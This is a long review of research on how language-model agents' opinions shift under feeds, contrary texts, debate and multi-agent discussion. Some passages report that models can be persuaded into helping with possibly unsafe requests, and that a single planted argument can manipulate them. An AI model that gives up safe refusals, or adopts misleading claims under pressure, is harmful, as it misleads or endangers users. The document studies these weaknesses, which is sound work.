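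The evidence that opinions narrowed is weaker. Usman and Williamson chose one side in each trial and counted how many of its six agents were still on that side at the end. The peer feed lowered this share by 3.9 percentage points in the main models, or about one more agent leaving that side in every four trials. Most of the drop came from one small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, where the share fell by 12.5 points. The share didn't change in Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. In the larger models it fell by 1.0 point on average, which could easily be chance. The researchers describe the drop as suppression of minority views, although both sides started with the same number of agents.

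The design can't separate the effect of reading peers' posts from the effect of ranking them, because the control group saw no posts. Agents given the same five posts might borrow words from them regardless of how the program chose the posts. Usman and Williamson propose adding a feed of unranked posts. If wording converged just as much with that feed, changing the ranking would not help. Testing a diversity rule would require a further comparison with a feed that deliberately includes both sides.

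The two conditions with hostile accounts tested whether an argument is more persuasive when it comes from several sources. In one, a single account argued for one side, and in the other, four accounts made the same argument in different words. Every agent saw exactly one hostile post per round in both conditions. Four accounts were not reliably more persuasive than one. The estimated difference was slightly positive in the main models and slightly negative in the larger ones, and either could be due to chance. Outside the experiment, a group of accounts can still gain influence by reaching more readers.

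A platform that shows agents posts from the other side must first identify those posts correctly, which proved difficult in an earlier, exploratory stage of the study. Two language models judged whether agents' posts supported or rejected a piece of misinformation, and they agreed on only 43.6% of the labels. A measure based on similarity of meaning confused endorsements with rebuttals.

### A live platform of agents

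Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X whose users are all language-model agents. A person writes a short backstory for each agent, which then posts, searches, replies and follows others on its own, with a memory of its past actions. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed about 7 million posts made by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

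The agents showed homophily. Their posts were 1.22 times as similar to posts from their own community as to posts by random outsiders. This could mean that agents chose similar accounts or grew alike after connecting, so Hashemi and Macy also examined each pair at the moment one followed the other. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow accounts that were already similar to them.

The agents also seemed to influence one another. The similarity between connected agents grew about sixfold over a year, including among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. At the same time, the agents' posts drifted away from their backstories.

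However, the study is descriptive, and influence is not the only possible explanation. If all the agents on the platform were becoming more alike, connected agents would too. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), who also studied Chirper.ai, note in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* that the platform switched underlying models in about July 2023. Hashemi and Macy also found that the agents' posts became easier to identify as machine-written over time, which could reflect a general change in style. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same months would help separate influence from a platform-wide change.

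Fadaei and colleagues did more to separate agents' choice of whom to follow from the influence of the accounts they followed, though they studied gendered language, not political opinions. GPT-4o-mini scored each agent's posts every week from 0 for the most masculine-coded language to 100 for the most feminine-coded. In the first eight weeks, agents preferred to follow accounts with scores similar to their own. When the gap in scores was one standard deviation wider, the odds of a new follow were 17.5% lower. This preference later disappeared and then briefly reversed. Between weeks 33 and 48, agents' own scores moved towards those of the accounts they followed.

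If opinions followed the same pattern, the timing of a diversity rule would matter. A rule introduced after the first few months would leave in place the networks that agents had already formed with similar accounts, just as those networks were starting to influence them. Suggesting varied accounts to new agents might work better than adding opposing posts later.

Evidence from Moltbook, the newer agent network, is mixed. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that individual agents changed little in response to the other agents they interacted with, and that the network did not reach a consensus. *MoltNet* reports that agents converged on the norms of their communities. Both findings may be right if agents adopt a community's way of posting without adopting its opinions, much as Usman and Williamson's agents began using slightly more similar words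 without reliably changing sides.

### Why the results may not apply to people

Together, these studies show that language-model agents can sort themselves into groups of similar agents and pick up some of one another's language. They don't show that people would respond to the same feeds the same way. The agents on Chirper.ai differ clearly from people in politics.

Hashemi and Macy identified 1,988 agents there with a clear political leaning, 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative. They used assortativity to measure how strongly agents connected with their own side. It is 0 when ties ignore political leaning and 1 when every tie is within a side. The agents scored 0.13, against 0.58 in a human network. They scored 0.78 on a separate measure of polarization, well above the human range of 0.33 to 0.42. A simulation calibrated to match people on one of these measures could still be badly wrong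 on the other.

The weak political sorting on Chirper.ai suggests that much of the sorting on the simulated platform, where the baseline was −0.84, may come from telling the agents to be partisans. Larooij and Törnberg gave their agents parties and ideologies taken from an election survey. Agents on Chirper.ai have backstories about anything from anime to cats, and Hashemi and Macy inferred the agents' politics from their posts. The two studies also use different measures and models. Agents told to be partisans might also resist a diversity rule more than an assistant with no assigned party would.

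The wording of a persona can matter as much as its content. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the personas in their simulated network from bullet points into prose without changing the information. Agents running on GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action as before, such as a reply or a repost, 99.7% of the time, but directed it at the same target only 55.1% of the time. Assortativity fell by 0.194, a larger change than the rise of 0.105 to 0.145 in Ye and colleagues' earlier audit, when they started the network with more links within camps. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rewriting the personas had almost no effect on assortativity.

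In the later study, the probability that an agent is active affects assortativity in all four models tested, including GPT-5.2, for which the earlier one had found no significant effect. The length of the memory window also affects it in the other three models.

Larooij and Törnberg repeated their baseline with a Llama model and with DeepSeek-R1 and found the same general patterns, but they report results for the interventions only with GPT-4o-mini. The small improvement from bridging could therefore depend on the model or the wording of the prompts. They present their findings as a starting point for further research, partly because language models are opaque and biased.

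Their simulation also leaves out how users experience the platform. An agent acts whenever the program picks it, regardless of what its timeline shows. People can close the app, and earlier research that Larooij and Törnberg cite suggests that chronological feeds often make them use a platform less. An intervention that works on agents could fail on people because they stop reading.

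## Assistants that read long texts from the opposing side

When a user gives an assistant a book, the text goes into its context, so the assistant can't skip it the way an agent on a simulated platform can ignore a post from the other party. Experiments on such assistants therefore test two assumptions behind any diversity rule, that contrary material has an effect and that the effect is an improvement. The first assumption holds for most models. The second is much less certain, because many models also change their answers when someone only rearranges the material.

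### Asking, exposing and asking again

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models a question, gave each one a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the same question again.

The reading task used 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics. The texts covered 14 topics, mostly political and historical figures and their publications. Half leaned conservative and half progressive. The researchers capped the length at 80,000 words. In a second task, called research, the model searched the web and chose its own sources on the topic.

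The researchers measured a model's stated belief by having it choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. They measured its behaviour by giving it a practical task in which each option implied a stance, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. The table gives the percentage that changed.

| Model | Stated belief after reading | Stated belief after research | Behaviour after reading | Behaviour after research |
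|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Stated beliefs changed less when models chose their own sources. According to Geng and colleagues, research agents collect short excerpts and write brief summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions, so much less of the original text reached the models' context. The smaller change therefore doesn't mean that the models picked sources they agreed with. A diversity rule that adds summaries of opposing views may likewise change stated beliefs less than one that adds the full texts.

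Models' stated beliefs and behaviour often changed by different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour changed about twice as much as its stated beliefs. After doing research, GPT-5 hardly changed its stated beliefs but changed about a tenth of its actions. Checking for bias only by asking a model's opinion would miss this difference.

Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs became 4.5 percentage points more conservative after it read conservative texts and 4.5 points more progressive after it read progressive ones, but 18.4% of them changed. If both figures count the same answers, about 11.5% moved towards the text and 7% moved away from it. Some of the changes therefore probably happened because the model's answers are unstable. Researchers could estimate how many by having the model read a neutral text of the same length and answer again.

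### What in a text changes the answer

The models generally shifted more as they read longer conservative texts, up to 80,000 tokens, while any shifts from progressive texts came early. Most of the models leaned progressive at the start (GPT-5 gave conservative answers to about 22% of the questions), so they had more room to move to the right.

In a smaller test with six texts and ten questions, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences closest in meaning to each question. Grok 4 changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, whether they hid 10 sentences or 200. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than what it says about the issue. But a text of 80,000 words has perhaps 4,000 sentences, so hiding 200 would leave most of its arguments in place. When Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences, it still changed 77% of its answers.

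Other evidence does suggest that framing matters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that all seven models in its main analysis moved towards political assumptions built into a question, and that contested terms could reverse a model's position. Text can also affect an answer simply by being in the context. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a statement to the context changed the probability of a model's usual answer whether the statement was true or false. A rule that counts posts for and against a policy would not account for either effect.

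### Debate and persuasion

Models changed far more in conversation. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after debating another model, and 72.7% after ten rounds in which the other model tried to persuade it with facts. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. Stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

These numbers don't show that conversation is more persuasive than reading, because the questions were different. The conversations covered moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, and the researchers picked requests that one model accepted and another refused. A model that changes its mind about such a request may have started helping with something harmful. Claude 4 Sonnet often refused these requests and was hard to persuade, so it looks closed-minded on this measure.

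### Openness and instability

An AI system that changes its position easily is not entrenched, but it may just follow whatever it read last. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how nine models responded to human-written arguments on up to 107 contested issues. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When it saw one argument in favour alongside three against, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. A single argument moved eight of the nine models by more than 50% on at least one issue.

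A small share of opposing material can have a large effect, which helps a diversity rule work but also helps anyone who can plant a misleading article. Triedman and Shmatikov call their measure open-mindedness but say that it also measures how easily someone could manipulate the model, and they decline to say which score is best. The danger is easier to see when questions have correct answers. GPT-4o, the best of the nine models in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases after three rounds of misleading persuasion.

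Suppose two agents start with neutral views on tax, at 0, and read the same ten posts. Five posts argue for a tax cut (+1) and five for higher taxes (−1). Each post moves an agent 30% of the way towards its position. The first agent reads the five posts for a cut and reaches 0.83, then reads the other five and ends at −0.69. The second agent reads them in the opposite order and ends at +0.69. The agents now disagree, although both had a balanced feed and changed their minds readily.

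When the posts alternate, an agent that starts with one for a tax cut ends at −0.17, and an agent that starts with one for higher taxes ends at +0.17. Alternating shrinks the gap between them by three-quarters but doesn't eliminate it. Psychologists call this overweighting of later evidence a recency effect, and overweighting of earlier evidence a primacy effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) traces both to work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth on how people adjust their beliefs.

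### What good updating would look like

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, gives the same result in any order:

final odds = initial odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × L₁₀

Each L is how many times more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, given the evidence already counted. Suppose the claim is that a tax cut would raise employment. If five posts each double the odds and five halve them, the odds end where they began. If the five posts in favour contain better evidence and each multiply the odds by four, both agents should end at 32 times the initial odds, even though the feed has five posts on each side. A copy of an earlier post has an L of 1 and should not change the odds.

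An agent that ignored everything would also be unaffected by order, so a second test is necessary. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the fact that a rational agent can't predict which way its own belief will move:

E[Δb | b] = 0

where b is the current belief, as a probability, and Δb is the next change in it. If an agent expected its belief to rise, it should have raised it already. The researchers fit a straight line to many pairs of b and Δb and use its slope as the score. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. The two agents in the tax example would score about −0.97, because after ten posts almost nothing remains of where they started. The sign of the score can therefore distinguish entrenchment from this kind of instability.

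When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on questions from r/ChangeMyView. At a slope of 0.103, a belief of 0.9 rises by about 0.04 more per step than a belief of 0.5. On forecasting questions, slopes further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average slope, from 0.075 to 0.072. However, He and colleagues studied how models reason about material they already have, and left the models' response to new outside evidence for future work.

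A rule that always supplies the opposing side makes it harder for an agent to update its views well. An agent that knows it is about to read the best case for higher taxes should not expect to end up more in favour of them. If the case is weaker than it expected, it should become more confident in its original view. Claude 4 Sonnet moved on average towards whichever side it read, which suggests that it treated a one-sided book as a fair sample of the evidence.

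### Experiments that reverse the order

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether the order of arguments affects a model's decision. The study used 15 legal appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Models wrote arguments for each party, and 20 model set-ups then decided the cases. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, 16% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting.

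Some of these changes would have happened even if the order had stayed the same. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time on its higher reasoning setting. Two runs on the same case would therefore differ in 8% to 15% of trials, depending on how the unusual verdicts are spread across cases, so reversing the order may have had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time on its higher setting, and two runs would differ in at most 6% of trials, so the order clearly affected its verdicts.

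Three of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured whichever party came first, and five favoured whichever came second. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) also found no common direction. Swapping the order of a correct text and a conflicting one changed results by anything from −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points. A designer therefore can't correct for order by always putting the neglected side last. Naphade (2026), *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models balanced documents on yes-or-no questions and found a modest effect. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first. In discussions among several agents, those who speak first have more influence on the group's answer, according to *When Order Matters* (2026).

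The order in which opposing sides speak does not always matter much. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), two agents debated whether documents were relevant to a search, and swapping who went first changed 3.3% of the labels. That test covered only cases where the agents had agreed, so it left out the hardest ones.

Results for GPT-5 nano show that a single test of openness can mislead. On its lowest reasoning setting, the model changed its verdict 82% of the time when given only an argument for the other side. When it was given both sides, the stronger advocate won only about 58% of the time, the lowest figure for any set-up. The first result makes the model look very open, but the second makes it look stubborn. Suttle and Lillis suggest that it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so its verdicts are partly random. If such a model showed no overall bias after a balanced feed,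 that would not be evidence that it had weighed the two sides.

### Equal space and unequal influence

Balanced reading seems to make models harder to sway. Naphade gave models one document on each side and then added more on one side. These models needed more evidence to change their answers than models that started with no documents, and repetition influenced them less. That would help against someone who floods a feed with copies of one claim. But the experiment doesn't show whether the steadier answers were more accurate.

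Without the balanced start, repetition changed models' answers more often than variety did. When every document opposed a model's first answer, paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, while distinct documents changed it in 63% to 68%. Paraphrases add no new evidence, so a diversity rule should remove near-copies before it counts the posts on each side.

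Even without duplicates, giving two sides equal space does not give them equal influence. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen and Llama models both sides of real debates in one conversation. The models preferred left-wing participants in 61% of comparisons and right-wing participants in 33%. Human voters had split their votes more evenly.

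The models favored left-wing reasons as well as left-wing conclusions. In a controlled version, simulated users defended the same position for different reasons, for example opposing a tax rise because it burdens workers or because it expands the state. The models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. A model's weights can therefore be biased even when its feed is balanced. Further training could remove this gap. It was 13.1 points in a Qwen model trained on political articles from Wikipedia, but −1.2 points in one trained on matching articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok.

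The arguments that a rule adds may also have little effect on a model because they are new to it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of what would change someone's mind with what had changed people's minds. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and too little to novelty, which a diversity rule is supposed to supply.

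### When one user supplies most of the input

Many assistants get most of their input from one person, and models respond differently when an opposing argument comes from the user. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 adopted a counterargument 36.2% of the time when it came as a user's reply and 26.5% of the time when the model compared both views side by side. In the legal experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher reasoning setting changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it read an opposing argument alone, and in 55% when the conversation contained its own earlier verdict and the user then argued against it. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict less often when the earlier verdict was included. A record of an agent's own opinion, which anchored the agents in Sarangi and colleagues' simulation, can therefore make another model more likely to change its opinion.

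Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how users and a chatbot influence each other. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a statement opposing their view. The others argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. For half of the people who argued with it, the chatbot also had personal information about them, including their initial opinion and their reasons for it.

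People's opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale after they talked to the standard chatbot and 0.75 points after they read the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points, and the gap between its position and the user's fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. The personalised chatbot's position moved by 1.48 points. The researchers conclude that personalisation strengthened the effect, but a difference that large between the two chatbots would arise by chance about one time in ten.

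The shift in the chatbot's opinion is also hard to interpret because the researchers had told it which opinion to express. The user may have influenced it, or it may have drifted back to a more moderate view it would have expressed without the instruction. A conversation in which the user said nothing about the topic would help distinguish these explanations.

Either way, the result is a problem for diversity rules that assign an opponent. The chatbot in this experiment had that role, and it gave up much of its opposition within one conversation. If it saved its final position to memory, the next conversation would start with the two sides closer together. Participants noticed that the chatbot had moved towards them but underestimated how far, so a user might mistake its growing agreement for independent support.

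## Groups of agents that start with different facts and opinions

When several agents discuss a question, each agent's feed consists of the other agents' messages. A diversity rule can give the agents different facts or opinions at the start, or it can select which messages they read in each round. If the question has a right answer, researchers can judge the rule by whether the group reaches it. On a contested question, they can conclude little from agreement, because the agents may have combined all their information or lost most of it.

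### How multi-agent debate works

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version.

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Every agent reads all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and answers again.
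3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The group's final answer is the one that most agents give.

The agents in a debate are often copies of one model, so their first answers differ only because models generate text with some randomness. Taking a majority vote on those answers, without any discussion, uses less computation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Solo and Consistency* that existing forms of debate do not beat such methods, or a strong single agent, on the same budget, but that their own version, which prunes the discussion, does.

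### Why plain debate may not raise accuracy

Zhu and colleagues start from a 2025 model by Choi and colleagues, in which agents learn only by counting answers. Each agent begins with some imaginary counts for every option and picks an option with a probability equal to that option's share of the counts. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it read.

Suppose five agents each begin with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If three of them answer correctly, everyone's counts become six and four, and the chance stays at 60%. If all five are right, it rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, it is still 60%:

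E[p_t | history] = p_{t−1}

where p_t is the chance that an agent answers correctly after t rounds. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Under the martingale score of He et al., a similar property of an agent's own beliefs counts as a sign of good reasoning. But p_t is the chance of being right, as judged by someone who knows the answer, so good evidence should raise it. It doesn't rise in the counting model because the other agents' answers contain no information beyond the beliefs that all the agents started with.

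Discussion can make the group's vote less accurate. In the example, the five agents pick the right answer 68.3% of the time if they vote immediately, but only 66.7% of the time if they vote after one round of discussion, because by then they have all counted the same answers and tend to make the same mistakes.

Real agents also read reasons, and they may recognise a sound argument that they failed to find themselves. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the counting model leaves this out. Still, when they ran eight tests with each of two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, five agents using plain debate for five rounds did worse than an immediate vote in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

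### Starting with more varied answers

Zhu and colleagues' diversity rule is to generate ten answers instead of five and start the debate with the set of five that has the most distinct answers. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Some of that improvement comes from generating five more answers.

They prove that the rule can't reduce the chance of success, provided that debates with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to succeed. But that condition assumes most of what the proof is supposed to show, and it can fail on easy questions. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right, two give a wrong answer B, and one gives a different wrong answer C. Five answers chosen at random would include 3.5 right ones on average. The most varied five must include both B and C, so they contain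 at most three right answers, which lowers the chance of success in the counting model. If only one of the ten is right and the other nine agree on a wrong answer, the most varied five always include the right one, while a random five include it half the time.

In the experiments, the varied start beat plain debate in 15 of 16 comparisons but beat an immediate vote in only 11. On the full MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it did worse than the vote with both models, scoring 74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen and 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama. In debates without the rule, the variety of the starting answers was barely correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama), so it accounted for less than 1% of the differences in gain.

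Teaching agents how to weigh one another's answers worked more reliably. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10 and to take the others' ratings into account. They rewarded ratings that matched how often the agents were right. They prove that using these ratings raises expected accuracy if more confident answers are more often correct. Even without the varied start, these agents beat an immediate vote in 15 of 16 comparisons.

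The extra training explains some of that gain, but probably not all of it. When both groups had a varied start, agents trained with confidence ratings beat agents trained only to pick the best answer in 15 of 16 comparisons. A diversity rule that supplies more answers may therefore achieve little unless the agents can tell which ones deserve more weight.

### Selecting the most varied answers in each round

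Another rule acts during the discussion. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model an agent as inferring the idea behind a question from the question itself and from the other agents' messages:

support for an idea ∝ the agent's own support × P(z₁ | idea) × … × P(z_n | idea)

where z₁ to z_n are the messages, and each P is how likely that message would be if the idea were correct. If a message is twice as likely under idea B as under idea A, six copies of it multiply the odds of B by 2⁶, or 64. By Bayes' rule, the five extra copies should have no effect. As the number of similar messages grows, they drown out both the remaining messages and the question.

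Adding agents is therefore unlikely to correct an error they all share. In an example from Estornell and Liu, several models answered a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" incorrectly because they confused West Virginia with Virginia.

"Diversity pruning" keeps the messages that differ most from one another and deletes the rest before the next round. It provably makes the group less likely to settle on a misconception that at least half the agents share. In an experiment with a majority answer planted among 11 messages, pruning also made the models less likely to repeat that answer.

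But pruning usually reduced accuracy when used on its own. With six agents and ten rounds, it did worse than plain debate in 13 of 16 comparisons, although many of the differences were small. Agents running on Mistral 7B scored 58% on MMLU with pruning, 65% with plain debate and 66% without discussion. Pruning probably reduces accuracy because unusual answers are often wrong, so a rule that favours them removes good answers and keeps bad ones. The rule also judges difference by comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers. Embeddings work poorly for arithmetic because very different calculations can have similar ones.

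Pruning did better as part of a longer procedure. Estornell and Liu first removed the less relevant messages, then selected for variety, and finally had a model correct errors in what remained. The full procedure beat plain debate in 13 of 16 comparisons. Correcting errors without any selection beat it in 11, so variety was probably not the main source of the improvement.

In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report better results for a newer rule of this kind. A separate model picks the messages that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and passes them on unchanged. The agents also see the result of the last vote and how uncertain each agent was when it wrote its message. With four small models, average accuracy over six tests was 2 to 10 percentage points higher than in plain debate and 1 to 6 points higher than with a vote. Giving agents only the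 vote result or only the uncertainty scores helped less. Selecting for disagreement may therefore work when agents also have information that helps them discount weak messages.

Variety can also come from a single model. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, compared a model's internal activity on prompts that support a claim and prompts that challenge it. They then shifted the activity along that difference by several amounts and combined the resulting predictions. They report that this matched or beat debate between separate agents with a fraction of the computation.

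### Revision both corrects and corrupts answers

Average accuracy can hide how much a discussion changed. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) compared the majority answer of three copies of one model before and after three rounds of debate. The table shows the results for GLM-4.6 on 200 multiple-choice questions.

| Majority before debate | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
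|---|---|---|
| Right | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but debate had corrupted six answers and corrected five.

In a larger set of 6,525 debates, 251 right majorities became wrong and 804 wrong ones became right, which raised accuracy by 8.5 points. The counting model can't explain this gain. The agents may have responded to good reasons, but ties could account for part of it. When three agents give three different answers, there is no majority, and Li and colleagues' procedure picks the alphabetically first option. If the agents later agree on the right answer, the procedure may count this as a correction even though no wrong majority existed.

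In a follow-up experiment across 12 settings, Li and colleagues compared debate with private revision, in which each agent saw only its own previous answer. Private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties between answers counted as wrong. When ties instead earned the credit expected from choosing randomly among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate. This suggests that much of debate's advantage in this experiment came from getting agents to agree on an answer, which reduced ties.

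How often agents change their answers is a poor guide to whether debate helps them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, 71% and 73%, but debate turned 8.5% of Llama's correct majority answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.2% of Sonnet's. Debate also corrected some answers and made others wrong in all 11 set-ups that Li and colleagues tried with models that reason at length before answering.

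Keeping the original majority answer and ignoring the debate would have prevented all 251 corruptions in the larger set, but it would also have lost all 804 corrections. This would be worthwhile only if losing a right answer were at least 3.2 times as bad as gaining one is good. Stopping only the risky debates is also difficult. About 59% of corruptions began in the first round, but the early disagreement that preceded them also preceded corrections. A diversity rule that protects minority answers or delays agreement faces the same trade-off, so a fair test would count both the wrong and the right agreements it prevents.

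### Lost facts on contested questions

Nobody can fill in such a table for a contested question, because it has no agreed answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measured how many facts remained at the end of a discussion and how the agents' positions changed. They used 1,044 news stories and 710 moral dilemmas that readers had disagreed about. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In one, a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before a trip abroad. She now plans to stop reminding him and to go alone if he misses the deadline.

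GPT-5 split each story into short factual statements, about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for a news story. It marked about eight of them as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone judged the issue. It then arranged the facts into four overlapping sets, none of them complete. Each agent received one set and a position, yes or no, and wrote a post that was meant to include all its facts. For three rounds, each agent read other agents' posts and updated its own, with instructions to keep its facts as far as possible. Agents could read either everyone's posts or only those of their neighbours in a tree or a chain.

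The table shows the percentage of critical facts that had disappeared from every agent's post after three rounds. The ranges cover the three ways of connecting the agents.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5–64.7 | 67.8–72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.5–23.3 | 35.1–38.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 21.7–22.8 | 28.3–29.6 |

Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. On news stories, GPT-4.1 agents that revised their posts three times without reading other agents' posts lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% when all the agents read one another's. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly, which may be why it lost the most facts. When Wan and colleagues asked the models what some news articles were about, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

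The experiment's design probably increased the losses. After the first post, an agent's prompt contained its own last post and the posts it had received, but not its original facts. Once a fact was missing from all of those posts, the agent could not get it back. Agents that could reread their facts in a notes file might lose far fewer. Wan and colleagues suggest something similar, a shared record of evidence, but have not tested it.

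They also report that individual agents lost 60% to 85% of their critical facts, but this overstates the loss because newly learned facts lower an agent's score. In the passport case, one agent began with six facts and ended with two of them, plus one it had learned from the others. It had kept a third of its original facts, but the new fact raised the denominator to seven, so its score was 2/7, or 28.6%. An agent that kept all six and learned six more would score only 50%.

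The surviving facts were more general than the lost ones, and they could give a false impression even when each was true. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present anywhere in the group would seriously mislead a reader in 31% of dilemmas after one round and 64.5% after three. For news stories, the figure rose from 34% to 58%.

Wan and colleagues tested whether discussion also damages judgment, using dilemmas where people agreed and a single model with all the facts had given the right answer. The group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of cases. This test could detect only harm from discussion, because the researchers had excluded every case that the single model got wrong. Li and colleagues' method would also have counted cases where discussion corrected a mistake.

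### Attempts to preserve facts and disagreement

Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, which kept their positions much more varied but had little effect on how many facts they retained. These agents would do well under a rule based only on viewpoint diversity, even though they were still forgetting the facts behind their disagreement.

Using different models slowed the loss of facts, probably mainly because Gemini and Qwen lose fewer facts than GPT-4.1. After three rounds on news stories, a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents retained 59.8% of critical facts, while a group of three GPT versions retained 35.7%. When each model in the mixed group discussed the stories only with copies of itself, and every agent read all the others, the three models still retained 56% on average. Neither change addresses another weakness the researchers found: a single agent with false information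 can spread it through the group.

### Agreement and the base-model prior

Wan and colleagues measured viewpoint diversity with the entropy of the agents' yes-or-no positions, which they call stance entropy. Among GPT-4.1 agents, it fell steadily with each round and ended much lower than in discussions among people. Some of that gap was inevitable because the researchers had chosen dilemmas that divided people.

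The groups often settled on the answer that the underlying model gives on its own. The majority position matched that answer in 72% to 76% of cases for GPT-4.1, 59% to 71% for Gemini and 66% to 73% for Qwen. Wan and colleagues conclude that the base model's prior pulls the agents towards agreement. This is plausible, but the model had read the whole story when it answered alone, so the group and the model might have agreed because the facts supported that answer.

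Groups that begin in agreement are a clearer test, because no opposing argument can explain a change of position. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026) put pairs of agents with the same strong opinion in a chatroom for 20 messages. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on eight American political topics, such as abortion and gun control, with 50 conversations for each combination. Another model classified the position in each message.

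Pairs of conservative agents often began writing liberal messages, sometimes after only a few turns, while liberal pairs rarely moved the other way. If agents only reinforced one another, the conservative pairs should have stayed conservative. When agents running on a version of Mixtral discussed climate change, 92% of conservative pairs drifted towards liberal positions, as did 96% of groups of five and 86% of groups of ten. In several combinations, only one of the two agents drifted, so a tendency to agree with a partner can't have started the drift.

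The size of the drift is less certain than its direction. Coppolillo and colleagues counted a conversation as drifting if even one message crossed to the other side. If the classifier mislabelled one message in a hundred, about 18% of 20-message conversations would be counted by mistake. The program also rewrote an agent's instructions to match its latest classified opinion, so a single stray message or labelling error could become permanent. A second classifier found drift in 93% of the conservative climate conversations, but also in 30% of the liberal ones, where the first had found none.

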